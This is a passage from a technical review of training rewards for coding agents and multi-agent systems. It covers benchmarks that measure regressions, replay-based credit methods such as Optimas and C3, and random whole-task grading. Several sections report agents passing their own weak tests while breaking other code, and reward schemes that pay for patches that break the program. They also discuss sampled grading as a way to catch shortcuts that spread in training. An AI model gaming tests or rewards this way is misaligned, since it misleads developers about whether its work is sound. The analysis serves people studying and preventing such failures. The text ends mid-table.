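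The method therefore suits a review of many independent studies better than a large program in which any broken part can ruin the result. A prover that can find only unstable arguments loses even when its answer is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. Their results are proofs about idealised debaters, not experiments with trained models. Three of the authors later corrected an error in how an earlier version of the main theorem defined stability.

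### Programs written by many hands

Dividing work into small pieces can also fail because nobody has time to understand the whole. Ought's *Factored Cognition* project studied whether people could solve hard problems through small contributions from helpers who don't know the big picture. *Solving math problems by relay* describes one of its experiments, from late 2018, in which players took turns working on programming puzzles. Each player had ten minutes, then passed the code and notes to someone who hadn't seen the previous work. The teams solved some puzzles, but less efficiently than one person working alone.

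One player remembered opening ten-page documents that took the full ten minutes to read. The player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear, self-contained step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Work couldn't always be divided this way, because finding a bug often requires understanding both the problem and the code. One of the organisers later said the experiment hadn't settled much, since the choice of puzzles, the teams or the software might have caused the difficulties.

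Language models read ten pages in seconds, so this bottleneck matters less for them. But *CooperBench* and *SpecBench* showed that they still have trouble making separate pieces of a program work together.

The speed of agents may make the problem worse. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes Mario Zechner, creator of the agent framework Pi, on how quickly agents' mistakes accumulate. A person can write only so much code in a day, which limits how many mistakes they can add, while a team of agents has no such limit. This is an experienced developer's opinion, not a measurement, but it points to a practical difficulty, since the more code agents produce, the harder it is for anyone to read it as a whole.

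## Coding agents that pass the target tests and break other code

A *regression* is behaviour that worked before a change and fails after it. When agents write code faster than anyone can read it, developers rely on tests to find regressions. Large programs usually come with tests for what they already do, so researchers can count regressions much more easily than they can count themes missing from a book summary.

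### Target tests, protected tests and everything else

Many coding studies use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people checked by hand. The agent gets a project's code from just before a real fix, together with a description of the problem, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). As Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains, a program then applies the patch and runs two groups of tests:

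- *Target tests*, or fail-to-pass tests, failed before the fix and have to pass now.
- *Protected tests*, or pass-to-pass tests, passed before the fix and have to keep passing.

Behaviour that no test covers has no effect on the score.

Suppose the login page of an online shop crashes when someone enters an unknown email address. An agent changes the function that looks up customers so that it raises an error if it finds nobody:

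```python
def find_user(email):
    if email not in users:
        raise UserNotFound    # the old code returned None
    return users[email]
```

It also adds a few lines to the login page that turn this error into the message "No account with this address". But the sign-up page, in another file, calls the same function to check that an address is still free:

```python
def sign_up(email):
    if find_user(email) is None:
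        create_account(email)
```

For a new customer, `find_user` now raises the error, and the program never reaches the line that creates the account.

| Behaviour | Kind of test | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown address at login brings up a message | Target | Works |
| Known address can log in | Protected | Works |
| New customer can sign up | Protected, if the project has such a test | Broken |
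| Monthly script invites people who have no account | None | Broken |

The patch fails only if the project has a sign-up test. Otherwise, it gets full marks even though the shop can't register new customers. A reward based on the target tests alone isn't factored, because this patch raises the reward while making the program worse. Protected tests solve the problem only for behaviour that somebody thought to test.

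### Twenty requests in a row

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) followed agents through many changes to the same program. They turned the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests. For each request, the agent starts a new conversation and gets a written specification and the code as the previous request left it. After the agent submits its work, hidden tests check this request and all earlier ones. The agent doesn't learn the result, and the next request follows even if the work was wrong.

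Ten models each attempted every chain eight times. On average, 51% of attempts ended with a program that passed all the hidden tests, ranging from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. Only 39% of all attempts did so without missing a request or breaking a passing test along the way. Depending on the model, the agent introduced a regression in 23% to 43% of attempts, although it sometimes repaired the regression later.

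Small error rates are enough to produce these results, as in any long chain of parts. An agent that fails 3% of requests completes all 20 without a failure 54% of the time, and one that fails 6% does so 29% of the time. The measured rates of first failures were roughly in this range, and a constant failure rate predicted each model's share of failure-free chains to within three percentage points.

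Cuadron and Gupta classified the failures in two ways. One was to ask another language model for the main cause. The other was to look at which tests failed:

| First failure in a chain | Share, by model |
|---|---|
| Regression, according to the judge model | 37–55% |
| Broke a passing test but met the new request, according to the tests | 31–45% |
| Broke a passing test and missed the new request, according to the tests | 4–8% |
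| Only missed the new request, according to the tests | 49–62% |

The test figures are more reliable than the judge models' labels. Two judge models agreed on the label for only 55% of an earlier set of 275 failures. But when a second model re-examined the doubtful cases, it attributed 795 of all 4,787 failures to hidden tests that were stricter than the specification or conflicted with it.

Most of the regressions damaged the agent's own earlier work. A protected test failed in 1,251 of the failures that the judge labelled as regressions, and in 1,111 of these the broken tests belonged to an earlier request in the same chain. In one case, GPT-5.6 had to change some decorators (wrappers that modify how a function behaves) that it had written for request 8, in a conversation it could no longer see. It searched the project's history for older code that might depend on them, found that they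 had "only just" appeared in the latest commit, and concluded that it had nothing to preserve. It redesigned them, and two tests from request 8 failed.

This is a handover failure with the same model on both sides. In the second conversation, the model has the code from the first but not the reasons for it.

An unnoticed mistake also makes the next request more likely to fail. Three models failed 22% to 29% of the requests that came right after a miss. Those requests might be harder than average, so the researchers also gave the models the same requests on the developers' correct code, and the models failed 6% to 14% of them. The difference was 9 to 19 points, although the smallest difference, for Claude Fable 5, could be due to chance. Agents rarely recovered by themselves, and only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again.

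### Agents that pass their own tests

The agents in this experiment ran some kind of test before 97% of their submissions, but this hardly helped. They missed 8.3% of requests after a successful test run, compared with 8.6% overall. They had mostly tested what they had written, which wasn't always what the request asked for.

*TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) measures how often agents break existing tests while they build something new. Its 199 tasks all use Scorch, a program that translates calculations on large arrays of numbers into fast code. Most tasks add a feature, and many require changes to code that existing features share, so a small mistake can break many other calculations. The agent writes its own tests for the new feature and passes the task only if these and all the existing tests succeed.

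The seven agents passed between 22.1% and 64.8% of the tasks. Depending on the agent, 44.1% to 65.4% of failures included regressions. Newer models also broke existing tests less often. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 16% of tasks, compared with 27% for its predecessor.

In many failures, the agent passed most or all of the tests it had written. Claude Opus 4.7 passed at least 90% of its own tests in 68.6% of its failures, but this figure combines regressions with cases in which it failed one or two of those tests. GPT-5.5 is a clearer example of regressions, since in 19 of its 82 failures it passed every test it had written but broke an existing test.

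These numbers may overstate the problem, because the task descriptions told agents not to run the test suite. A developer would normally let an agent run it and fix what it had broken. But the benchmark is also lenient because it has no hidden tests for the new features, so an agent can pass more easily by writing easy tests for itself.

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) directly measures whether agents write good tests. In 90 of its tasks, an agent writes tests for existing code. A program runs those tests on the working code, then runs them again after replacing the relevant code with a stub that does nothing. Good tests pass on the working code and fail on the stub.

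A common problem was weak assertions, which are checks that broken code can also pass. In one task, a function had to process incoming email and return a number, but the stub always returned 0. GPT-5.4 tested the function on messages that had already been read. For those messages, a correct function also returns 0 and leaves the mailbox unchanged, so the test passed with the stub too. The reference solution used cases with a visible effect, such as an unread message that the function has to mark as read.

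Agents mostly tested what a function should do and rarely what it should leave unchanged. This matters for regressions because the tests an agent adds become the protected tests for later changes. If the shop's sign-up test had only checked that the page loads, it would have kept passing even when nobody could register.

### Fixes that stop halfway

A patch can also repair one part of a program and leave other parts that need the same repair unchanged. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-bench Science*, collected 119 tasks from 98 scientific software projects. Agents can use public tests while they work, and private tests run after they submit. Four of the eight agents scored as follows:

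| Model | Public tests | Private tests | Private target tests | Private protected tests | Tasks with every private test passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.6% | 75.1% | 68.6% | 97.4% | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 73.2% | 65.8% | 96.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5.6 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 70.0% | 96.3% | 40.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 96.6% | 51.8% | 38.3% | 95.2% | 14.3% |

Claude Opus 5 came close to a perfect public score but fully solved fewer than half of the tasks. Most of the gap seems to come from incomplete repairs, since the agents kept about 95% to 98% of the protected tests passing. These averages make regressions look a little rarer than they are, because an agent that breaks one of 40 protected tests still scores 97.5% on them but fails the task, and a task with no protected tests counts as 100%.

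Xu and colleagues attributed 21 of Claude Opus 5's 58 failed attempts, and 48 of DeepSeek-V4-flash's 91, to repairs that didn't cover or fit the rest of the system. One task concerns software for magnetic resonance spectroscopy, a medical scan that measures chemicals in the body. The program has to apply a correction along every path that handles part of the spectrum, so fixing only one file loader isn't enough.

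Refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, causes similar problems. Raghavendra and colleagues found that every model would have passed 60% to 80% of 70 such tasks on tests alone. Pass rates were about 15 to 40 percentage points lower on a checklist of essential quality requirements, which another language model graded. Even the best model often missed some of the places that needed changing. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to replace two old methods with a new one, but it added the new one without removing the old ones. Leftover code like this may break nothing at first, but a later agent could fix one version and overlook the other.

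### What maintainers would merge

A project's maintainers can notice problems that its tests miss. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests, and the maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch they reviewed. About half of the patches that passed weren't good enough to merge, even after an adjustment for how strict the reviewers were.

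The adjustment was necessary because the maintainers also rejected good work. They accepted only 68% of 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged.

Maintainers could reject a patch because it broke other code, didn't solve the problem, or was badly written, so "half" is not a rate of regressions. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to criticism. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches.

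In February 2026, OpenAI argued that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured progress at the frontier. *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) summarises OpenAI's reasons as faulty test design and contamination, meaning that the problems had appeared in the models' training data. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

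That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, even if every problem outside the audit is sound. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% were flawed. A benchmark score can therefore understate an agent's ability because of these faults, or overstate it because protected tests are missing.

### Choosing which tests to run

Running all the tests before submitting a patch helps prevent regressions, but in a large project it can take too long. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) presents a tool that selects the tests most closely related to a change. The tool analyzes the program without running it and records which functions call one another, which files import which, and which tests go with which code. It then ranks tests of the changed code above tests that reach it through a chain of calls. In the shop example, the tool could select the sign-up test because `sign_up` calls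 `find_user`, even though the two are in different files.

The agent receives the result as a text file that it can search. The researchers tried this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with Qwen3-Coder 30B, a fairly small model:

| | No help | Told to write tests first | Told to write tests first, with the test map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected tests broken | 562 of 9,245 (6.1%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.9%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.8%) |
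| Patches that broke at least one | 26 of 86 | 25 of 75 | 25 of 74 |
| Issues resolved, out of 100 | 31 | 31 | 29 |

With the map, the number of broken tests fell by 72%, but the number of patches that broke something hardly changed. Two tasks account for 390 of the 407 fewer failures. On one, the agent without help broke all 322 protected tests, and the agent with the map broke 12. On the other, the agent without help broke all 80, and the agent with the map submitted no patch. The map may help prevent patches that break many tests at once, but the results don't show that it makes regressions less common, and Alonso and colleagues did not test for statistical significance.

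The agent also broke more tests when it was told to write tests first but not told which existing tests mattered. The researchers suspect that the long instructions left a small model with less room for the code. In a second trial, with a different model and 25 tasks, neither version of the agent broke any protected tests, so the trial adds no evidence about regressions.

### Protected tests in the reward

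These studies all measured finished agents, so they do not show that split training caused the failures. Cuadron and Gupta's experiment comes closest to a causal result, but it shows only that agents do worse on code that already contains a mistake.

A developer can still use the same tests for training by making protected tests part of the reward. The way the reward combines them with the target tests makes a big difference. Suppose the shop has 5 target tests and 195 protected tests, 4 of which involve signing up:

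| Patch | Tests passed | Reward for the share of tests passed | Reward only if all tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 195 of 200 | 0.975 | 0 |
| Fixes the login page, breaks sign-up | 196 of 200 | 0.980 | 0 |
| Fixes the login page, keeps sign-up | 200 of 200 | 1 | 1 |

If the reward is the share of tests passed, the agent gets more reward for a fix that breaks sign-up than for doing nothing, and almost as much as for a correct fix. Requiring every test to pass removes this problem, but early in training, most GRPO groups would then contain only failed attempts.

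Another possibility is to subtract a penalty. Alonso and colleagues suggest scoring finished agents by

$$\text{net score} = \text{resolution rate} - \alpha \cdot \text{regression rate}$$

with $\alpha$ above 1, because breaking working code usually does more harm than failing to fix a bug. A training reward could take the same form, but the designer has to decide how to count regressions. With $\alpha = 2$ and the share of broken tests as the regression rate, their agent scores 25.4 with the test map and 18.8 without help. If the regression rate is the share of the 100 tasks in which the agent broke something, both score −21. The first version mainly discourages disasters, and the second treats one broken test as seriously as 300.

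For long projects, the reward should also include tests of the agent's earlier work. Cuadron and Gupta's grader already runs such tests after every request, so it could supply this reward. With it, GPT-5.6 would have earned less for redesigning its decorators. To learn from this reward, an agent needs some way to find out what the earlier code was for, such as notes or tests it left in the project.

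Feedback about only the current request can lead agents to break other code. When an agent failed a request, Cuadron and Gupta told it "verification failed" and gave it one chance to repair its work. The average share of completed chains of requests rose from 51% to 59%, but the share of chains with at least one regression also rose, by 3 to 9 percentage points. The experiment involved no training, but rewarding agents only for passing the target tests would encourage the same kind of hasty repair.

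### What each check costs and misses

Running tests costs little compared with running the agent. Cuadron and Gupta estimate that the computation for one hidden check costs about a tenth of a cent, and the median check took 16 to 17 seconds. For a chain of 20 requests, the model calls cost $9 to $22 on average, depending on the model, or roughly $0.45 to $1.10 per request. But many of their projects were small, and the estimate leaves out the work of writing and maintaining the tests.

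| Check | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| All existing tests | Computation, which can be slow in large projects | Behaviour that nobody tested; any test that the agent can weaken |
| Tests selected by code dependencies | Building and updating the map | The same, plus connections that only appear while the program runs |
| Hidden tests | Writing new tests and keeping them secret | Whatever their authors didn't foresee |
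| Human review | Expert time for every patch | Problems that are hard to notice by reading code |

Selected tests are most useful while the agent is working, because it can run them after every edit. A developer can then run the full suite before accepting each patch, or only on a random sample of patches if that takes too long.

Hiding tests from an agent makes it harder for the agent to fit its code to them, but also makes the tests less useful as feedback. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, agents repaired between a tenth and a third of their failures when they saw only "verification failed", compared with between a quarter and a half when the message included the failing test's name.

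Replacing human reviewers with language models doesn't yet seem to work well. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models each judge 2,180 implementations, half of them wrong. Seven of the models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong ones. The other three were stricter, but they rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Human reviewers, like METR's maintainers, are inconsistent too. But they can object to a change that passes every test, for example because they remember that the sign-up page depends on the code being changed.

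## Rewarding each part by its effect on the whole

A failed sign-up test shows that a program is broken, but if several agents wrote the program, the test doesn't show whose work has to change. Giving all the agents the same score rewards each one for improving the whole program, but each agent's score then also varies with the others' work. Checking each agent's work separately can miss what the others need from it. Some researchers therefore train a model to predict how one part's output will affect the final result. Others replace the output and run the rest of the task again to see how the result changes.

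### Training a local reward to predict the result

Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *OPTIMAS*, take the first approach. (They are a different group from the OpenAI researchers who studied book summaries.) Their method, Optimas, works on systems of several components that pass their outputs forward. A component can be a language model, a search tool or just a setting, such as how many documents to retrieve. Optimas trains a local reward for each component as follows:

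1. Run the system up to the component and keep everything it has produced so far.
2. Sample two different outputs from the component.
3. Run the later components on each output and average the global rewards.
4. Label the output with the higher average as preferred.
5. Train the local reward on many such pairs, so that it scores preferred outputs higher.
6. Improve the component, using its local reward as the score. For a model with trainable weights this means reinforcement learning, and for a prompt it means trying several and keeping the best.
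7. Accept the change only if the global reward rises on a small validation set (20 tasks in the experiments).
8. After an accepted change, collect a few new pairs and update the local rewards.

Steps 6 to 8 then repeat with another randomly chosen component.

The aim is a local reward $r$ that meets an alignment condition. For any input $x$ to the component and any two outputs $y$ and $y'$,

$$r(x, y) \ge r(x, y') \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}[R \mid y] \ge \mathbb{E}[R \mid y']$$

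where $\mathbb{E}[R \mid y]$ is the average global reward when the later components continue from $y$. Two outputs with the same local reward must therefore be equally good for the whole, which rules out a check that gives every acceptable hotel a 1.

The condition is close to factoredness, but it lets later components respond. If the flight agent picks a different flight, the hotel agent can choose again. This avoids the mistake in the bar problem with leaders and followers, where the designer replaced a leader's choice but left its followers' choices unchanged.

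### Two summaries and eight runs

Suppose the first component in the Lisbon system summarises the traveller's emails, and the later agents make their bookings from the summary. Summary A mentions that the meeting starts at 8 a.m. Summary B leaves this out and has more about food. The developer runs the later agents four times on each:

| Summary | Global reward in four runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
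| A | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0.75 |
| B | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Optimas labels A as preferred and trains the local reward to reduce the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If both summaries have the same local reward, the loss is 0.69. If A's is higher by 2, the loss is only 0.13.

Eight runs, four per summary, are weak evidence, though. If both summaries led to success half the time, one would still come out ahead by two or more successes in 29% of comparisons. If A's true success rate were 60% and B's 40%, the label would be right about 59% of the time and wrong about 17% of the time, and the rest would be ties. With 16 runs per summary, it would still be wrong about 9% of the time.

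The local reward learns from many pairs, so random mistakes in the labels partly cancel out. Optimas relies on this. In their cost estimate for one system, Wu and colleagues count only two runs per pair, one for each output.

### What Optimas gained

The researchers built five systems and compared Optimas with other ways of tuning them. The scores below are percentages, or the equivalent on a scale from 0 to 100:

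| System | What it does | Untuned | Best other tuning method | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Predicts the next product a shopper will choose | 21.2 | 21.9 | 24.2 |
| PubMedQA | Answers medical questions from research abstracts | 57.5 | 67.9 | 69.1 |
| STaRK-Prime | Searches a biomedical database | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| HotpotQA | Answers questions that need several documents | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
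| BigCodeBench | Writes code, tests it and revises it | 36.7 | 35.7 | 38.9 |

The Optimas paper reports an average relative gain of 11.92% over the best baseline. But for Amazon and BigCodeBench, it doesn't compare Optimas with the highest of the other scores. Using the highest other score for all five systems gives an average gain of about 10.6%.

Some of the gains also come from very few cases. On the Amazon test set of 99 shoppers, Optimas got three more right than the untuned system, and on the 70 coding tasks it solved one or two more. The gains on STaRK-Prime and HotpotQA are much larger and harder to attribute to chance.

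One baseline used the same pairs as Optimas, but its local reward measured how similar an output was to the preferred one. The tuned system did worse than the untuned one on three of the five tasks, and its score on HotpotQA fell from 33.8 to 21.2. So improving the parts on a plausible local reward can make the whole system worse, even when the reward comes from examples that worked.

It also seems hard to guess which output will help the whole system. GPT-4o, given 20 examples, picked the better of two outputs 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. The trained local rewards were right 78% of the time on average, from 65% on PubMedQA to 91% on BigCodeBench. When the researchers tuned one component with local rewards of different accuracy, the more accurate rewards generally led to higher global rewards.

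Optimas trained model weights only in the Amazon system. In the other four, it changed prompts, numerical settings and the choice of model, so these results provide little evidence about how well the method would work for reinforcement learning on long tasks.

### Why the improvement can stop early

Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, Optimas ends at a configuration that can't be improved by changing any single component. This isn't necessarily the best configuration, because Optimas changes one component at a time.

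The writer and reader from the file-format example would keep using the old format, because switching either one alone breaks the program. Their local rewards would come to score the old format higher, and the validation step would reject the new one even if it were proposed.

The proof also assumes that each local reward ranks outputs correctly and that each component has a single best configuration. A local reward that ranks 78% of pairs correctly can stop the process even earlier, or lead to bad changes that only a test on the validation set catches.

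### Replaying the rest of a run

The results of the eight runs in the summary example can also be used directly as a training signal, without a model that predicts rewards. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this called C3. It holds fixed everything before one agent's message, samples several alternatives for that message, and lets the later agents finish the task from each. The advantage of an alternative is its average result minus the average result of the others. Summary A's advantage is $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$, and summary B's is −0.5.

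If one run's result has variance $\sigma^2$, then with $n$ alternatives and $c$ runs of each, the advantage has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{c} \cdot \frac{n}{n-1}$$

For two summaries with four runs each, the variance is $\sigma^2/2$. With a success rate of about 50%, $\sigma^2$ is 0.25, so summary A's advantage is 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.35. The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula, because the replays measure one message at a time.

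Replaying from the middle gives the right answer on average only if the record (the *trace*) contains everything that affects what happens next. In a team that communicates by text, this means every message, tool result, stored memory and decision about who acts next. Random components can be sampled again instead of recorded, but if anything else that matters is missing, the answer may be wrong on average.

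The usual alternative to replaying is a *critic*, a model trained to predict how good each message is. Chen and colleagues compared both methods with a reference based on 16 new runs per message. C3's ranking of the alternative messages, from four runs each, had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference, close to the 0.73 between two such references. A critic trained on the same kind of data reached 0.29, and up to four times as much data didn't close the gap.

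Two agents then trained as a team on maths problems. The Reasoner wrote a plan, and the Actor used it to write the answer. The team trained with C3 solved 82.8% of the problems in the MATH500 test set, compared with 74.5% for a team whose agents shared one reward. The difference held across five training runs. On three other test sets, the difference between the teams was not statistically significant.

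That experiment limited each message to 512 tokens. With a limit of 2,048, the team trained with C3 scored 89.5% on MATH500, the team trained with the shared reward scored 89.0% (before its training broke down), and the untrained team scored 88.5%. Much of the 8-point gain may therefore have come from learning to fit good answers within 512 tokens. The 2,048-token test used only one trained team per method, which is too few to be sure.

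C3 also has trouble with early messages in long chains. In the two-agent team, two halves of the same replay data ranked the Reasoner's messages similarly, with a correlation of 0.64. For the first agent in a ten-agent chain, the correlation was 0.01. The error in each estimate still followed the formula, but that agent only restated the problem, and its wording hardly affected the final answer, so the differences measured with four runs per alternative were mostly luck.

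### Free-riding under a shared reward

When all agents receive the team's reward, an agent can earn full marks without contributing anything. This is *free-riding*. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, try to prevent it with a method called CCPO. Their team has a Thinker, which reasons about a maths problem, and a Solver, which reads this reasoning and answers. For every attempt, the Solver also answers the same problem without the Thinker's message. The Thinker's credit is the team's result minus the Solver's result alone, which is a difference reward with "no message" as the default:

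| Team's answer | Solver's answer alone | Thinker's shared reward | Thinker's credit in CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | −1 |

In the second row, the Thinker was unnecessary, and in the last row it was harmful. The shared reward doesn't distinguish these cases from the ones above them.

The Solver can't get the same kind of credit, because without it there would be no answer. Its reward combines the team's result with the result it gets working alone, and the team's result counts for more if the Thinker has helped in the past.

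CCPO may do less against free-riding than the table suggests. Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the score of the Solver's separate answer doesn't change the Thinker's average update. Apart from CCPO's later rescaling, a shared reward therefore pushes the Thinker in the same direction on average. The subtraction may still reduce noise, because a shared reward reinforces an empty remark whenever the Solver happens to succeed, and these accidents take many attempts to cancel out. But the Solver's separate answer is also partly luck, so subtracting its score can add noise too.

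With GRPO, CCPO beat the shared reward on MATH500 by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points for all four models tested. These were single training runs, and with 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about two points from sampling alone. But on another test set, one model scored 45.0% with CCPO and 57.5% with the shared reward. CCPO also used more computation.

After training with CCPO, removing the Thinker lowered the Solver's score on MATH500 by 1.4 to 4.6 points, so the Thinker was contributing. Li and colleagues report these figures only for teams trained with CCPO, so they don't show whether a shared reward would have led to more free-riding.

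Removing an agent also measures something different from replacing its message. When Chen and colleagues deleted the first agent's message in a three-agent team, the average result fell by only 0.02 on 52 questions where different messages had led to different results. An agent can therefore appear useless on average even though its choice of message matters a lot. C3 compares the messages with one another, so it can reinforce the good ones.

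### Estimating credit without more test runs

*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) avoids scoring the replays. It runs the team as usual and fits a simple model that predicts the global reward as a sum of numbers, one for each agent's action. The later agents then respond to alternative actions, and the fitted model estimates the reward that would have resulted. As in Wolpert and Tumer's aristocrat utility, the method subtracts the average over the actions the agent might have taken, in this case given what the earlier agents did.

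A sum can't represent parts that work only in combination. In the file-format example, suppose all four combinations are equally common in the data. The best-fitting sum then predicts 1.5 points more for a reader that uses the new format, whatever the writer did. That prediction is badly wrong when the writer has just produced a file in the old format. Adding terms for pairs of actions fixes the problem, but the number of terms grows quickly with the number of agents and actions.

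Language models also don't choose from a short list of actions, so for a coding team, Deshmukh and colleagues sorted each agent's texts into groups with similar content and treated each group as an action. Over training, the team's average test score was 0.948 with COSAC and 0.867 with a shared reward. They describe this as a 61% reduction in *regret*, the distance from a perfect score. But one of the ten tasks accounts for 81% of the gain, and the comparison narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. In 22 of 30 pairs of runs, both methods ended with the same reward, so COSAC seems mostly to have helped the team learn faster.

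### What replay costs

The methods differ in what they run again and how often they need a new score for the finished task:

| Method | What stays fixed | What runs again | Extra scores for the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimas | Outputs of earlier components | Later components, on each candidate output | At least two per pair, plus validation |
| C3 | All messages before the one in question | Later agents, on each alternative | One per replay |
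| CCPO | The problem and the Solver's policy | The Solver, without the Thinker's message | One per attempt |
| COSAC | Outputs of earlier agents | Later agents, on sampled alternatives | None |

For the Amazon system, Optimas needed the equivalent of about 313 full runs, including validation. Two other tuning methods used 240 and 320.

In a small team, replay can need fewer messages than ordinary training. C3 sampled two plans from the Reasoner and four answers to each plan from the Actor, so it got eight final scores from ten messages. Eight separate attempts would have taken 16.

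This advantage disappears in long chains. Suppose a developer wants to assign credit to every message in a chain of ten agents, trying four alternatives per message and running each one four times. The replays alone take about 760 messages per task, compared with 80 for eight ordinary attempts. A single agent that works for 80 turns on a software problem would need far more. The developer could replay only a few important decisions, but would have to know which ones they are.

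Deshmukh and colleagues tested C3 on artificial choice problems, with the same number of interactions for every method. C3 learned more slowly than the shared reward at every team size, because replays used up interactions that could have gone into more updates. With ten agents, its regret was 0.273, compared with 0.125 for the shared reward and 0.102 for COSAC. Each action was a single choice, so C3 couldn't save anything by reusing long texts as it did in the maths team. The test also came from the developers of a rival method. Still, better credit for each message doesn't guarantee faster learning from the same number of interactions.

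### Bad scores, old estimates and live environments

All of these methods pass on any flaw in the global reward. In HotpotQA, the score measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, and unnecessary words lower the score. One component's local reward became higher for short outputs, and Optimas selected a prompt that limited their length. That may be what the developer wanted. But if the global reward for the online shop came only from the login tests, an exact replay would give full credit to the patch that breaks sign-up. Validation wouldn't catch the mistake, because it uses the same global reward.

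Estimates also go out of date as the parts change. Suppose the hotel agent always looks up the landing time itself. A summary that leaves the time out then works just as well, so the local reward comes to give no credit for including it. If the hotel agent later learns to skip the lookup, the omission causes failed trips, but the summariser's local reward stays the same until someone updates it. Drifting inputs are also a problem for the local rewards of later components, as they are for the upper levels of the book summariser.

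Optimas collects new pairs after each accepted change, ten per component in the Amazon system. C3 runs new replays in every round of training, which keeps its estimates current but takes more computation. COSAC updates the agents in the order in which they act, so the agents after the current one still behave as they did when the data was collected.

Replay may be impossible when agents act in the real world. An agent can't unsend an email to a hotel, and the last cheap room may be gone by the time a second run starts. Restoring the conversation's text doesn't restore the room, so C3's guarantee doesn't apply. COSAC needs no new scores, but if the later agents use live tools, sampling their responses means using those tools again. Its developers tested it only on fixed sequences in which each agent acts once. For the Lisbon trip, a developer could replace the booking sites with a simulator.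 But if every simulated hotel has a night porter, the replays will give the flight agent no reason to avoid landing at 23:50.

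## Grading a random sample of whole tasks

*Whole-task grading* means running all the parts together and scoring the final result. A good grader might spend half an hour on one rollout of the Lisbon trip, phoning the hotel and looking up the last bus, so the developer doesn't have time to grade them all. Instead, the developer can have someone grade a few finished trips picked at random. This works even when agents make real bookings that nobody can replay, because each trip only has to run once.

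Grading a random sample of whole tasks can reveal failures that the local checks miss, and the grades can also be used to correct the training reward. Finding failures takes surprisingly few grades, but correcting the reward takes more and depends on conditions that are easy to violate.

### How many grades it takes to find a failure

Suppose the whole task fails in 1% of runs even though every part passes its own check. If the developer grades a random 5% of 10,000 runs, the sample of 500 will contain five failures on average. The chance that it contains none is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%.

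More generally, if a fraction $p$ of runs fail, the chance that $n$ random grades miss them all is $(1-p)^n$. This drops to 5% when $n$ is about $3/p$:

| Share of runs that fail | Grades for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Grades for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The total number of runs hardly matters. With a million runs, 299 random grades are still enough to find a 1% failure.

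By the same calculation, if $n$ random grades include no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, used this bound to check software that restores an agent's tools to an earlier state. They found no mismatch in 20,480 restorations, which puts the error rate below 0.015%.

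Five failures are enough to read through and learn from, but too few to measure the rate well. Five in 500 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.3%, so the developer couldn't tell whether a week of training had doubled the rate.

Random grading easily catches a shortcut that spreads during training. With 1,000 runs per training step and a 5% grading rate, the grader sees 50 runs each step. A shortcut that ruins 10% of runs will almost certainly show up within one step, and one that ruins 1% will probably show up within six. But if an agent pays the wrong hotel once in 10,000 runs, the developer has to grade about 30,000 runs to be reasonably sure of seeing it.

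### Correcting the reward

Let $L$ be the cheap local score for a run, $G$ the whole-task score and $q$ the grading rate. Let $A$ be 1 if someone grades the run and 0 otherwise. The corrected reward is

$$R = L + \frac{A}{q}(G - L)$$

An ungraded run keeps its local score $L$. For a graded run, the developer adds $(G - L)/q$, where $G$ is the whole-task score and dividing by $q$ makes up for the runs that nobody graded. Since $A$ is 1 for a graded run and 0 otherwise, and every run is graded with probability $q$ whatever happened in it, $A/q$ is 1 on average, so the average reward is $L + (G - L) = G$.

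Suppose $L$ is 1 in 70% of runs, $G$ is 1 in 60%, and the two disagree in 10%. The disagreements must then all be runs like the Lisbon trip, in which the parts pass and the whole fails. With a grading rate of 10%, the rewards are:

| Parts | Whole task | Share of runs | Reward if ungraded | Reward if graded | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
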